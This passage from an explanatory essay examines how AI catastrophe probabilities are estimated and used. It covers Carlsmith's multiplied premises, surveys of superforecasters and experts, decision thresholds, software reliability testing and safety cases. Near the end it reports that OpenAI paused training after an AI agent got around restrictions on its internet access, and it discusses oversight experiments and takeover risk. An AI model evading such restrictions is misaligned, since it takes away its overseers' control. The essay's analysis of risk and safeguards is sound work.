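Carlsmith had discussed both problems in his report, along with a third, that a catastrophe could happen even if some of his premises were false. For example, developers might accidentally release a dangerous system that nobody would have chosen to use. He therefore called his result a lower bound and said he would probably add a percentage point or two. As with Hellman's figure for nuclear war, it is a lower bound only if the listed inputs are not too high.

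His main reply is that some events do need many things to happen, and a forecaster who treats such an event as a single claim can easily overlook this. He made the same point in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a discussion of the report. As a check, he reduced the argument to three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which multiply to 4.6%. The check provides little reassurance, because he had deliberately tried to keep his different versions consistent.

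Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, calls Carlsmith's 5% estimate much too low. He thinks survival is the outcome that needs many things to go right. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland makes the related complaint that Carlsmith should have asked how humanity could reach a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, as well as how it could avoid one. The choice of which outcome to break into steps greatly affects the estimate of a forecaster who avoids extreme numbers. If survival needs five successes and the forecaster gives each 80%, the chance of survival is 33% and the chance of catastrophe is 67%.

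Turning the argument round in this way can produce the opposite error, as *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple-stage fallacy* explains. Suppose there are ten independent routes to disaster, each with a true probability of 2%. The chance that at least one of them leads to disaster is about 18%. A forecaster who gives each route 10%, because 2% sounds too dismissive, gets about 65%.

A listed path to disaster can also leave out ways people might avert it. Carlsmith's third premise can be true even if careful developers have also built trustworthy systems, which could help detect and stop the dangerous ones. Someone who considers only the dangerous systems will assign too high a probability to the fourth and fifth premises. However, a correct conditional probability already accounts for every defence, and Carlsmith did consider warnings, regulation and commercial caution when he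 gave the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false, so the objection applies only to defences he forgot or undervalued. One forgotten safeguard that works half the time would cut his 5% estimate to 2.5%, while one forgotten route to disaster with a 5% chance would roughly double it. Nobody can tell from the list of premises which kind of omission is larger.

### Asking the same people for the whole risk

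The product of a person's probabilities for each premise can be compared with the same person's direct estimate for the whole argument. Carlsmith's *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* reports a project in which the company Good Judgment asked superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting ordinary events, to assess his premises. By May 2023, their median probabilities for the six premises were 80%, 90%, 58%, 25%, 5% and 40%. These multiply to 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%.

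A survey of 42 people interested in AI risk found a smaller gap. It appears in Bates's *'Dissolving' AI Risk*, an entry in an essay contest that the Future Fund, a charitable funder, launched in 2022. Multiplying the respondents' average answers for the separate steps gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe, given that someone builds AI with general human-level ability. When asked for the overall chance directly, they gave an average of 23.2%. Among the 14 who called themselves experts, the figures were 29.6% and 39.1%.

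All three gaps are in the direction Yudkowsky would expect, but they can also arise when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose one person gives 90% to each of two steps and another gives 10% to each. The average for each step is 50%, and the product of the averages is 25%. But the two people's own products are 81% and 1%, which average 41%. People who give one step a high probability often do the same for the next, and multiplying the group's averages ignores this correlation. The same can happen with medians.

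The superforecasters' answers also show how much a product can depend on an input that is hardly a forecast. They gave only a 40% chance that humanity's permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith, who gave 95%, considers this largely a question of ethics. Replacing only their 40% with his 95% raises their product from 0.2% to 0.5%. He lowered his own estimate only slightly after the exercise, because their written arguments had not persuaded him.

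### "Dissolving" the risk

Bates's essay is best known for a much lower figure from the same survey, 1.6%. Bates replaced the single value for each step with the whole spread of answers, a method that Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord had used in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018).

The Fermi paradox is the puzzle of why people see no sign of other civilisations in such a large universe. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord illustrated their answer with a simple case. A galaxy has 100 billion stars, and a civilisation arises at a star only if nine conditions hold, each with a probability of 1 in 10. The expected number of civilisations is 100, so an empty galaxy would be astonishing. If instead nobody knows the nine probabilities, and each could equally well be anything from zero to 1 in 5, the expected number is still 100, but the median is only about nine. The chance that the galaxy is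 empty rises to more than one in five, because one or two tiny probabilities can be enough to leave it empty.

Bates treated the steps to an AI catastrophe in the same way, repeatedly drawing an answer for each step from the survey and multiplying the draws. A single low draw makes the product low, so most of the products were small. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

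Whether that should reassure anyone depends on the difference between the median and the mean. For example, an argument might have four steps, each equally likely to have a true probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the others.

| Steps at 90% | Chance of this combination | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 in 16 | 66% |
| 3 | 4 in 16 | 7.3% |
| 2 | 6 in 16 | 0.81% |
| 1 | 4 in 16 | 0.09% |
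| 0 | 1 in 16 | 0.01% |

The median risk is 0.81%, and the risk is below 1% in 11 of the 16 combinations. But the mean is 6.25%, the same figure a forecaster would get by giving every step 50% and ignoring the spread. If 1,600 planets had these combinations in the stated proportions, an average of 100 would suffer the catastrophe. People on one of these planets who did not know which combination was theirs would face a risk of 1 in 16, and would need that figure for a single decision.

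The same reasoning applies to Bates's survey. With independent draws, the mean of the products equals the product of the means, which was 18.7% before Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, and slightly different afterwards. The 1.6% figure describes a typical draw, and someone deciding whether to accept the risk should not use it in place of the mean. The method suited the Fermi paradox because the question there was how likely it is that the number of civilisations is zero, and that probability depends on the spread of the draws.

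The spread is still useful for deciding what to study. In the example, learning that all four steps are at 90% would raise the risk from 6.25% to 66% and might justify drastic measures, while learning that at least one is at 10% would cut it to 2.3%. Bates similarly concluded that funders should spend much more on finding out whether the risk is high or low. The 6.25% figure also assumes that the steps are independent. If all four were always high together or low together, the mean risk would be 33%.

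### When experts disagree about every step

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, or MTAIR, also built a model on Carlsmith's premises. Its researchers pointed out that two weather forecasters seldom give a 15% and an 80% chance of rain for the same day, but that specialists in AI risk often disagree this much. Their model therefore has one layer for uncertainty about what will happen and another for differences between experts' probabilities. Users can see how the result changes with the choice of expert and give weight to general doubts, such as the poor record of detailed predictions about the distant future.

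The second layer shows the disagreement, but anyone making a decision must still combine the experts' estimates. The ordinary average of Thorstad's 0.00002% and the 65% given by another of Carlsmith's reviewers, Daniel Kokotajlo, is 32.5%. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which averages the two on a logarithmic scale and gives 0.06%, more than 500 times lower. Thorstad's extreme confidence has almost no effect on the ordinary average, but in the geometric mean one extremely confident person can outweigh almost anyone.

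Participants in an MTAIR workshop also questioned the steps themselves. The step involving $1 trillion of damage fits poorly with scenarios where AI systems gain power legally or through quiet manipulation. In those scenarios, there may be no visible damage until people have lost control, so changing the probabilities would not fix the problem.

One blogger's two estimates show how much the result can depend on the method of combining probabilities. In 2025 the blogger multiplied the probabilities of a chain of claims to get a 37.5% chance of "doom", then reduced it more than tenfold, to 3.38%, for general reasons such as superforecasters' lower estimates and past failed predictions of the end of the world. In 2026 the chain gave 42.2%, only slightly more, but the blogger dropped most of the reductions and took a weighted average instead. Giving 60% of the weight to the superforecasters'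 median of 0.88% and 40% to the chain produced a final estimate of 17.42%.

Applying the new method to the old 37.5% would have given 15.5%, so new evidence about AI accounts for only about two points of the 14-percentage-point increase. A reader who saw only the two published numbers might have thought AI had become five times as dangerous in a year. The writer called the 60% weight largely arbitrary. An 80% weight, the one used for superforecasters a year earlier, would have given 9.1%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds with the 60% weight would have given about 5%, close to the original figure.

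### Direct forecasts in 2026

Most surveys don't multiply steps. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports answers collected between 19 May and 10 June from AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In one question, the AI experts estimated how likely AI was to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. They answered for two futures, one in which AI in 2030 is still only a capable assistant and one in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

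| Median expert's probability | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These figures are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's. An AI-controlled weapon that killed a billion people would count in the survey, but would count toward his estimate only if it was part of a permanent takeover. His estimate also includes takeovers that leave nearly everyone alive, which the survey excludes.

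A direct forecast includes every route the forecaster has in mind, so it doesn't depend on a complete list of steps, and nobody can lower it by adding steps. But two people who both say 5% may have entirely different reasons. The Forecasting Research Institute reduces this problem by asking for written explanations. Forecasters agreed that faster progress would leave less time to adapt, but disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before a tenth of humanity died. Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises raise much the same question.

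The survey also gives medians, which a few very high answers hardly affect, so the average is probably higher. Even the lowest median, a 0.08% chance that at least a tenth of the world's eight billion people die by 2030, implies at least 640,000 expected deaths.

A few of the answers will be testable. The median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and a 25% chance that it would happen by 2031 if it happens at all. A good record on such questions would be some evidence of skill, though not necessarily of skill at judging the chance of a catastrophe a million times worse.

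### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability of AI takeover, and argue that none is good enough to guide policy. Insurers count similar past events, but no past event is similar enough to an AI takeover. Astronomers use well-tested physics to calculate the chance of an asteroid strike, but there is no such theory of AI. The third way is personal judgement, which they think gives governments no particular reason to act when forecasters disagree so widely.

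They also doubt that success at ordinary forecasting carries over to very rare events. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 300 comparable cases in which nothing happened to rule out a probability of 1% with 95% confidence. A forecaster who always says 1% when the true probability is 0.1% could therefore keep an excellent record for a long time.

One reply is that governments make a judgement about the risk even when they don't state it. An official who leaves AI companies alone because the risk is speculative is acting as though it were low. Carlsmith's defence of his numbers also applies, since people who write down 5% and 0.00002% can find the premise they disagree about. Both replies are reasonable, but they support using numbers to organise an argument more than treating 5% as a measurement. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard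 at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and one did so that July. The miss supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about forecasters, but it also makes the superforecasters' low estimates of the danger harder to rely on.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommended policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk turned out to be negligible, and opposed restrictions on AI development that only a high probability could justify. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will spread gradually through the economy, as electricity did, leaving people time to keep control of it. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from failures, and to collect evidence that reduces the uncertainty. Their claim that people will have time is itself a prediction, and someone who expects rapid progress could reject it while accepting everything they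 say about probabilities.

In May 2025 Max Tegmark, who had earlier worked on the safety of colliders, called on AI companies to calculate the probability of losing control of a highly advanced system before releasing one. His own estimate was about 90%. He named this probability the "Compton constant", after the figure for the first atomic bomb test, though that figure may not have come from a calculation.

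Tegmark did have some experiments to draw on. In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), he and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had weaker AI models try to supervise stronger ones in four games, and extrapolated from the results. They estimated that if the stronger system was rated 400 points higher on a chess-style scale, supervision would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate but about 9% of the time in a simulated conflict. A company that used one of these two games as a model of its own safeguards would therefore put the chance of failure at about 48% or 91%, depending on which it chose.

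## Rules for deciding when a probability is known only roughly

A company that calculates a 48% chance of losing control of an AI system should presumably make the same decision as one that calculates 91%, because both figures are far above any risk that most people would accept. Rough estimates can differ greatly without affecting a decision if they all fall on the same side of the threshold for that decision, so it helps to work out the threshold before arguing about the estimate.

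### The break-even probability

For a precaution, the threshold is its cost divided by the loss it would avert. Suppose a precaution costs $10 billion and would halve the chance of a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. If the catastrophe has probability p, the precaution pays for itself when

p > $10 billion / (0.5 × $100 trillion) = 2 × 10^-4, or 1 in 5,000.

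Analysts then estimate that p is between 10^-10 and 10^-6. The top of this range is 10,000 times the bottom, but the precaution isn't worth buying at any probability within it. It would avert an expected loss of $50 million at the top and $5,000 at the bottom. A study that only narrowed the range would not change this decision.

Ord and colleagues' formula for flawed arguments can reverse the answer. If there is a 1% chance that the analysts' model is wrong, and a 10% risk of catastrophe if it is, this possibility alone adds 10^-3 to the probability of catastrophe, five times the break-even probability. The precaution then averts an expected loss of $50 billion. The table shows the expected loss averted under other assumptions. It leaves out the risk calculated within the model, which adds at most $50 million.

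| Chance that the model is wrong | 0.1% risk if wrong | 1% risk if wrong | 10% risk if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $50 million | $500 million | $5 billion |
| 1% | $500 million | $5 billion | $50 billion |
| 10% | $5 billion | $50 billion | $500 billion |

The precaution is worth its cost in three of the nine cases. A sensitivity analysis should therefore vary the model's structure as well as its inputs, and check whether the decision changes.

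The precaution also has to work against dangers the analysts left out. If engineers designed it for the accidents in the model, it may do much less against others. If the unmodelled risk is 10^-3, the precaution has to remove at least a tenth of that risk to be worth $10 billion.

### Expected loss

These calculations follow the rule of choosing the option with the lowest expected loss, including the cost of any precaution. Supporters of this rule value consistency. If one agency pays $10 million to save a life while another turns down chances to save lives for $1 million each, moving $10 million from the first agency to the second would save nine more people.

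The main objection is that tiny, unknowable probabilities can determine the result. Kent estimated that the Earth could support another 10^17 lives. If a catastrophe would prevent all of them, a probability of 10^-12 means 100,000 expected lives lost and a probability of 10^-15 means 100, yet nobody could tell those probabilities apart. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) showed that the expected loss can grow without limit if the probability of ever larger losses falls slowly enough. The answer then depends on the largest loss the analyst includes.

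### Limits on tolerable risk

Regulators of dangerous industries often set limits in advance. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats an annual risk of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as normally intolerable, and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Between these levels, operators must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adding precautions until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to its benefit.

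British nuclear inspectors have used factors of 2 to 10 to judge when a safety measure's cost is "grossly disproportionate" to its benefit. In the invented case, a factor of 10 would lower the break-even probability to 2 × 10^-5, which is still well above the analysts' range.

American nuclear regulators use a benchmark of 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year for core damage. Aviation regulators set a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, and also require that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is. Touzet and colleagues found a similar mix of guarantees and probabilities in all five industries they compared: nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines. They want the same for AI, but say that its opacity makes guarantees hard to provide.

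Supporters of fixed limits argue that the limits protect individuals from bearing a large risk for other people's benefit, and stop companies from negotiating the standard after seeing the result. But a limit is useful only if someone can show that an activity meets it. In the invented case, a limit of 1 in a million would permit the activity if the analysts' model were right. If there were a 1% chance that the model was wrong, the risk would be about 1 in 1,000. The precaution would only halve that risk, which would still be far above the limit, so officials would have to forbid the activity.

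Limits on individual risk are also poorly suited to disasters that would kill everyone at once, as Kent argued about colliders. The Health and Safety Executive's separate guideline for large accidents treats one that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its probability exceeds 1 in 5,000 per year. Lowering that limit in proportion to the number of deaths gives about 10^-12 per year for eight billion deaths, although the Executive did not intend the guideline to be used this way.

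### Choices that work across many models

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making for problems where people can't agree on probabilities. In *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), Lempert, Popper and Bankes recommend testing a proposed plan against a very large number of possible futures to find the conditions under which it fails. Planners then revise and retest the plan, looking for a version that does acceptably in most futures, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

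RAND analysts used this method with a water agency in southern California. They found that its long-term plan did badly mainly when three things happened together: much less rain fell, climate change cut imported supplies more than expected, and less rain soaked into the groundwater. The agency could then look for ways to deal with that combination without agreeing on its exact probability.

Analysts often compare plans by regret, which is how much worse a plan does than the best one in the same future. In the invented case, buying the precaution has a regret of just under $10 billion if the model is right. Not buying it has a regret of about $5 trillion if the model is wrong and the risk is 10%, so the precaution is the more robust choice.

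The result depends on including the future in which the model is wrong. Without it, the precaution looks like a waste of money, but if analysts include every future they can imagine, an absurd one may determine the choice. The regrets help here because they imply that the precaution is worth buying on average only if the chance that the model is wrong exceeds about 1 in 500. People can debate whether it does without first agreeing on a probability for everything else.

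### Precaution against ruin

In *The Precautionary Principle* (2014), Nassim Taleb and colleagues propose a stricter rule for harms that are global and irreversible. They want supporters of an activity that might cause such harm to show that it is safe before it goes ahead. They argue that no later gain can make up for ruin, and that repeating a small risk eventually makes ruin likely. For local harms, in which they include nuclear accidents, they accept ordinary comparisons of costs and benefits.

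Some treaties ban a danger outright in this way. Jackson and colleagues cite the bans on chemical weapons, biological weapons and anti-personnel landmines as examples of treating some risks as categorically intolerable.

The rule is unclear when inaction could also be ruinous. For example, technology that could deflect an asteroid from the Earth could also steer one towards it, so the rule seems to forbid both building the technology and doing without it. Officials must also judge which suspected dangers are plausible enough to trigger the rule, and that is another judgement of probability.

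The legal scholar Cass Sunstein considered a related rule in *Maximin* (2020). Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Sunstein thinks it is generally a terrible rule for regulators, because it ignores how unlikely the worst outcome may be and what people give up to avoid it. He finds it more attractive when nobody can assign probabilities and the worst outcome is catastrophic, provided people don't have to give up too much to prevent it.

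Taken literally, maximin would rule out the $10 billion precaution. The precaution only halves the chance of catastrophe, so the worst outcome would still be a loss of $100 trillion, plus the $10 billion spent. Maximin would justify only a precaution that made the catastrophe impossible or less severe, and might then justify spending an enormous amount on it.

### Finding out more before an irreversible step

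Officials may also be able to postpone the decision and learn more. Suppose the activity in the invented case would bring benefits of $1 trillion, and nobody could stop it once it began. There is still a 1% chance that the model is wrong, with a 10% risk if it is. On present knowledge, the best choice is to buy the precaution and go ahead, which gives a net benefit of $940 billion after subtracting $10 billion for the precaution and $50 billion for the remaining expected loss.

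Now suppose a study could reveal for certain whether the model is right:

- **The model is right (99%).** Officials go ahead without the precaution and gain about $1 trillion.
- **The model is wrong (1%).** Even with the precaution, the expected loss is $5 trillion, far more than the benefit, so they call the activity off and gain nothing.

The expected net benefit rises to $990 billion, which makes the study worth up to $50 billion. Once the activity has begun, officials can no longer call it off. The study can then only save them the cost of an unnecessary precaution, so it is worth at most $9.9 billion. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher made the general point that an irreversible step has an extra cost because it removes the chance to act on later information.

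A less reliable study is worth less. If it would miss a flawed model half the time, a favourable result would still leave a 0.5% chance that the model was wrong. That is enough to justify the precaution, so the study would not save the cost of taking it. The study would be worth only about $20 billion, all from the option to cancel the activity. If waiting for the results cost $40 billion in delayed benefits, only the perfect study would be worth the wait.

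### How much testing would show that a system is safe?

Testing can show that a system is fairly reliable, but not that it almost never fails. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recalled that they became interested in this limit because some safety-critical systems were supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) argued that engineers often could not demonstrate that a system met such a requirement, even if it did.

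Suppose a system fails at an unknown constant rate λ, and an assessor begins by treating all rates as equally plausible. After t hours without a failure, the chance that it runs for another s hours without one is

P = ∫e^(−λ(t+s)) dλ / ∫e^(−λt) dλ = t / (t + s).

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, but only about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting another billion. To have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, it must first run for a billion hours without failure.

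By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that software fails less than once in a billion hours requires three billion hours of operation without a failure. Testing 1,000 copies at once would reduce the wait to about 342 years. The tests would also have to match real use closely, and a change to the software could make the earlier results irrelevant.

An assessor who already strongly believes that the system is reliable needs less testing, but the conclusion then rests mostly on that belief. In *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, Strigini and Fenton (1996) still considered it impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into use.

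Regulators have nevertheless approved such systems. According to *design for validation*, Britain's Civil Aviation Authority certified the Airbus A320, which depended on its flight computers, although the head of the authority's avionics department admitted that it could not fully verify the software. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out a similar tension in the engineering standard IEC 61508, which recommends statistical testing most strongly for software in its most demanding safety class but notes that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

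Later researchers looked for ways to rely less on an assessor's starting beliefs. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) describes a method that takes only the beliefs an assessor is willing to state and finds the least favourable conclusion consistent with them and the test results. Sometimes the method gives no confidence that a system is reliable enough, which means the evidence is too weak to rule out the unfavourable possibility. The method cannot correct for stated beliefs that are too optimistic.

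When a test fails, engineers also have to decide whether to restart the count after fixing the fault. The 2025 paper cites Littlewood and Wright, who found that it is more cautious to keep the failure in the record and assume that the fix made no difference. Under the same statistical approach as the rule of three, one failure raises the testing needed for a given limit by about 58%.

### Combining two arguments

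Since testing alone is not enough, engineers often build two independent systems and argue that they are unlikely to fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this idea in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the researchers ran each on a million test cases. The versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, partly because some cases were hard for everyone.

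A better approach combines two different kinds of claim. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, considered a complex system with a simple backup. Engineers can test the complex one to estimate how often it fails. The backup may be simple enough for them to prove, with some confidence, that it has no faults at all. The probability that both fail when needed is then

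P(both fail) ≤ P(main system fails) × P(backup has any fault).

If the main system fails 1 time in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the backup has a fault, the chance that the main system fails while the backup is faulty is 1 in 100,000. Multiplying is valid given these two numbers, because whether the backup has a fault does not depend on the situation the main system faces. But both estimates may be wrong for a shared reason. If the engineers misunderstood what both systems were supposed to do, they may have been too optimistic about each.

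A second argument can reduce confidence. In *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims for Software-Based Systems* (2007), Littlewood and Wright modelled an assessor who combined test results with a formal proof, and found that more favourable evidence could sometimes make the assessor less confident. For example, a very long run of perfect test results may be a sign that the test cannot detect failures.

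### Safety cases

Engineers in several industries combine tests, proofs and estimates in a safety case. They usually start with a claim that the system is safe, divide it into narrower claims and give evidence for each. They should also consider "defeaters", conditions that would make the argument fail.

A safety case doesn't have to include a probability, so it can use evidence that is hard to express as one, such as compliance with a design standard. But Touzet and colleagues warn that a safety case is no substitute for a risk model. Risk analysts try to trace all the routes to harm, whereas people writing a safety case look for the smallest set of evidence that would credibly support their claim. They also often replace a claim they can't test with one they can. For example, they may show that an AI system fails certain hacking exercises when the real question is whether criminals could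 use it to attack a power station.

The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, whose 2011 critique Touzet and colleagues discuss, argues that people trying to prove a system safe tend to notice evidence that supports them and overlook the rest. She would have them try to show that the system is unsafe instead. In 2006, for example, a fire destroyed a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, in Afghanistan and killed all 14 people aboard. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the aircraft's safety case, completed the year before the accident, had missed serious design flaws. It had left about 40% of the hazards it listed unresolved, and most of the people involved had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

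A safety case that needs many claims to be true is also less certain than any one of them. Even if its readers are 99.9% sure of each of ten independent claims, there is about a 1% chance that at least one is false, and a doubt of that size was enough to reverse the decision about the $10 billion precaution. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that risk models built from many inputs have the same problem, but think some kinds of model are easier to update when new evidence arrives.

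### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that companies developing the most advanced AI should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or release. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed applying this idea to training. It had just paused work on its most capable models because an AI agent had got around restrictions on its internet access.

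OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, says that structured safety documents "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". In this stage of training, a model learns from rewards for successful behaviour. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admitted that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new and complex behaviour appears as AI becomes more capable. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines do not cover the use of a model inside or outside the company.

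*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, written by 卜 for a Chinese financial news site, describes the stages of the proposed review. After a team writes its safety case, a colleague looks for gaps in it and writes a dissent with a separate assessment of the risk, and the team has to respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and each can veto the training run. The company should also have a plan ready to pause all the affected runs if a new problem might invalidate the argument.

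The dissent partly addresses Leveson's objection, since someone has the job of showing that the argument is wrong. But the dissenter works for the same company and may share the team's assumptions. Giving someone a veto also leaves open how high the risk has to be before they should stop a run. Two reviewers could agree that the chance of a serious incident was 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether to continue.

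In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the guidelines as far better than existing practice. He did not think following all of them would amount to a safety case for sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about relying on lists of risks. He also wanted OpenAI to count a model's attempt to misbehave as an incident even if something blocked it. Otherwise the company could overlook near misses, as NASA did with the eroded seals on the Shuttle.

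OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing model releases. It also described several layers of protection, so that if one failed, others could still prevent harm. How much these layers reduce the risk depends on whether they could fail for the same reason, as with the safeguards at the hypothetical chemical plant.

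Touzet and colleagues propose using risk models as part of the evidence for a safety case, for example to support the claim that its authors have found and estimated the main dangers. A risk model for AI will probably be incomplete, because nobody can list in advance all the ways an AI system might fail. But if a safety case includes one, reviewers can at least see which routes to disaster its authors considered and look for others.
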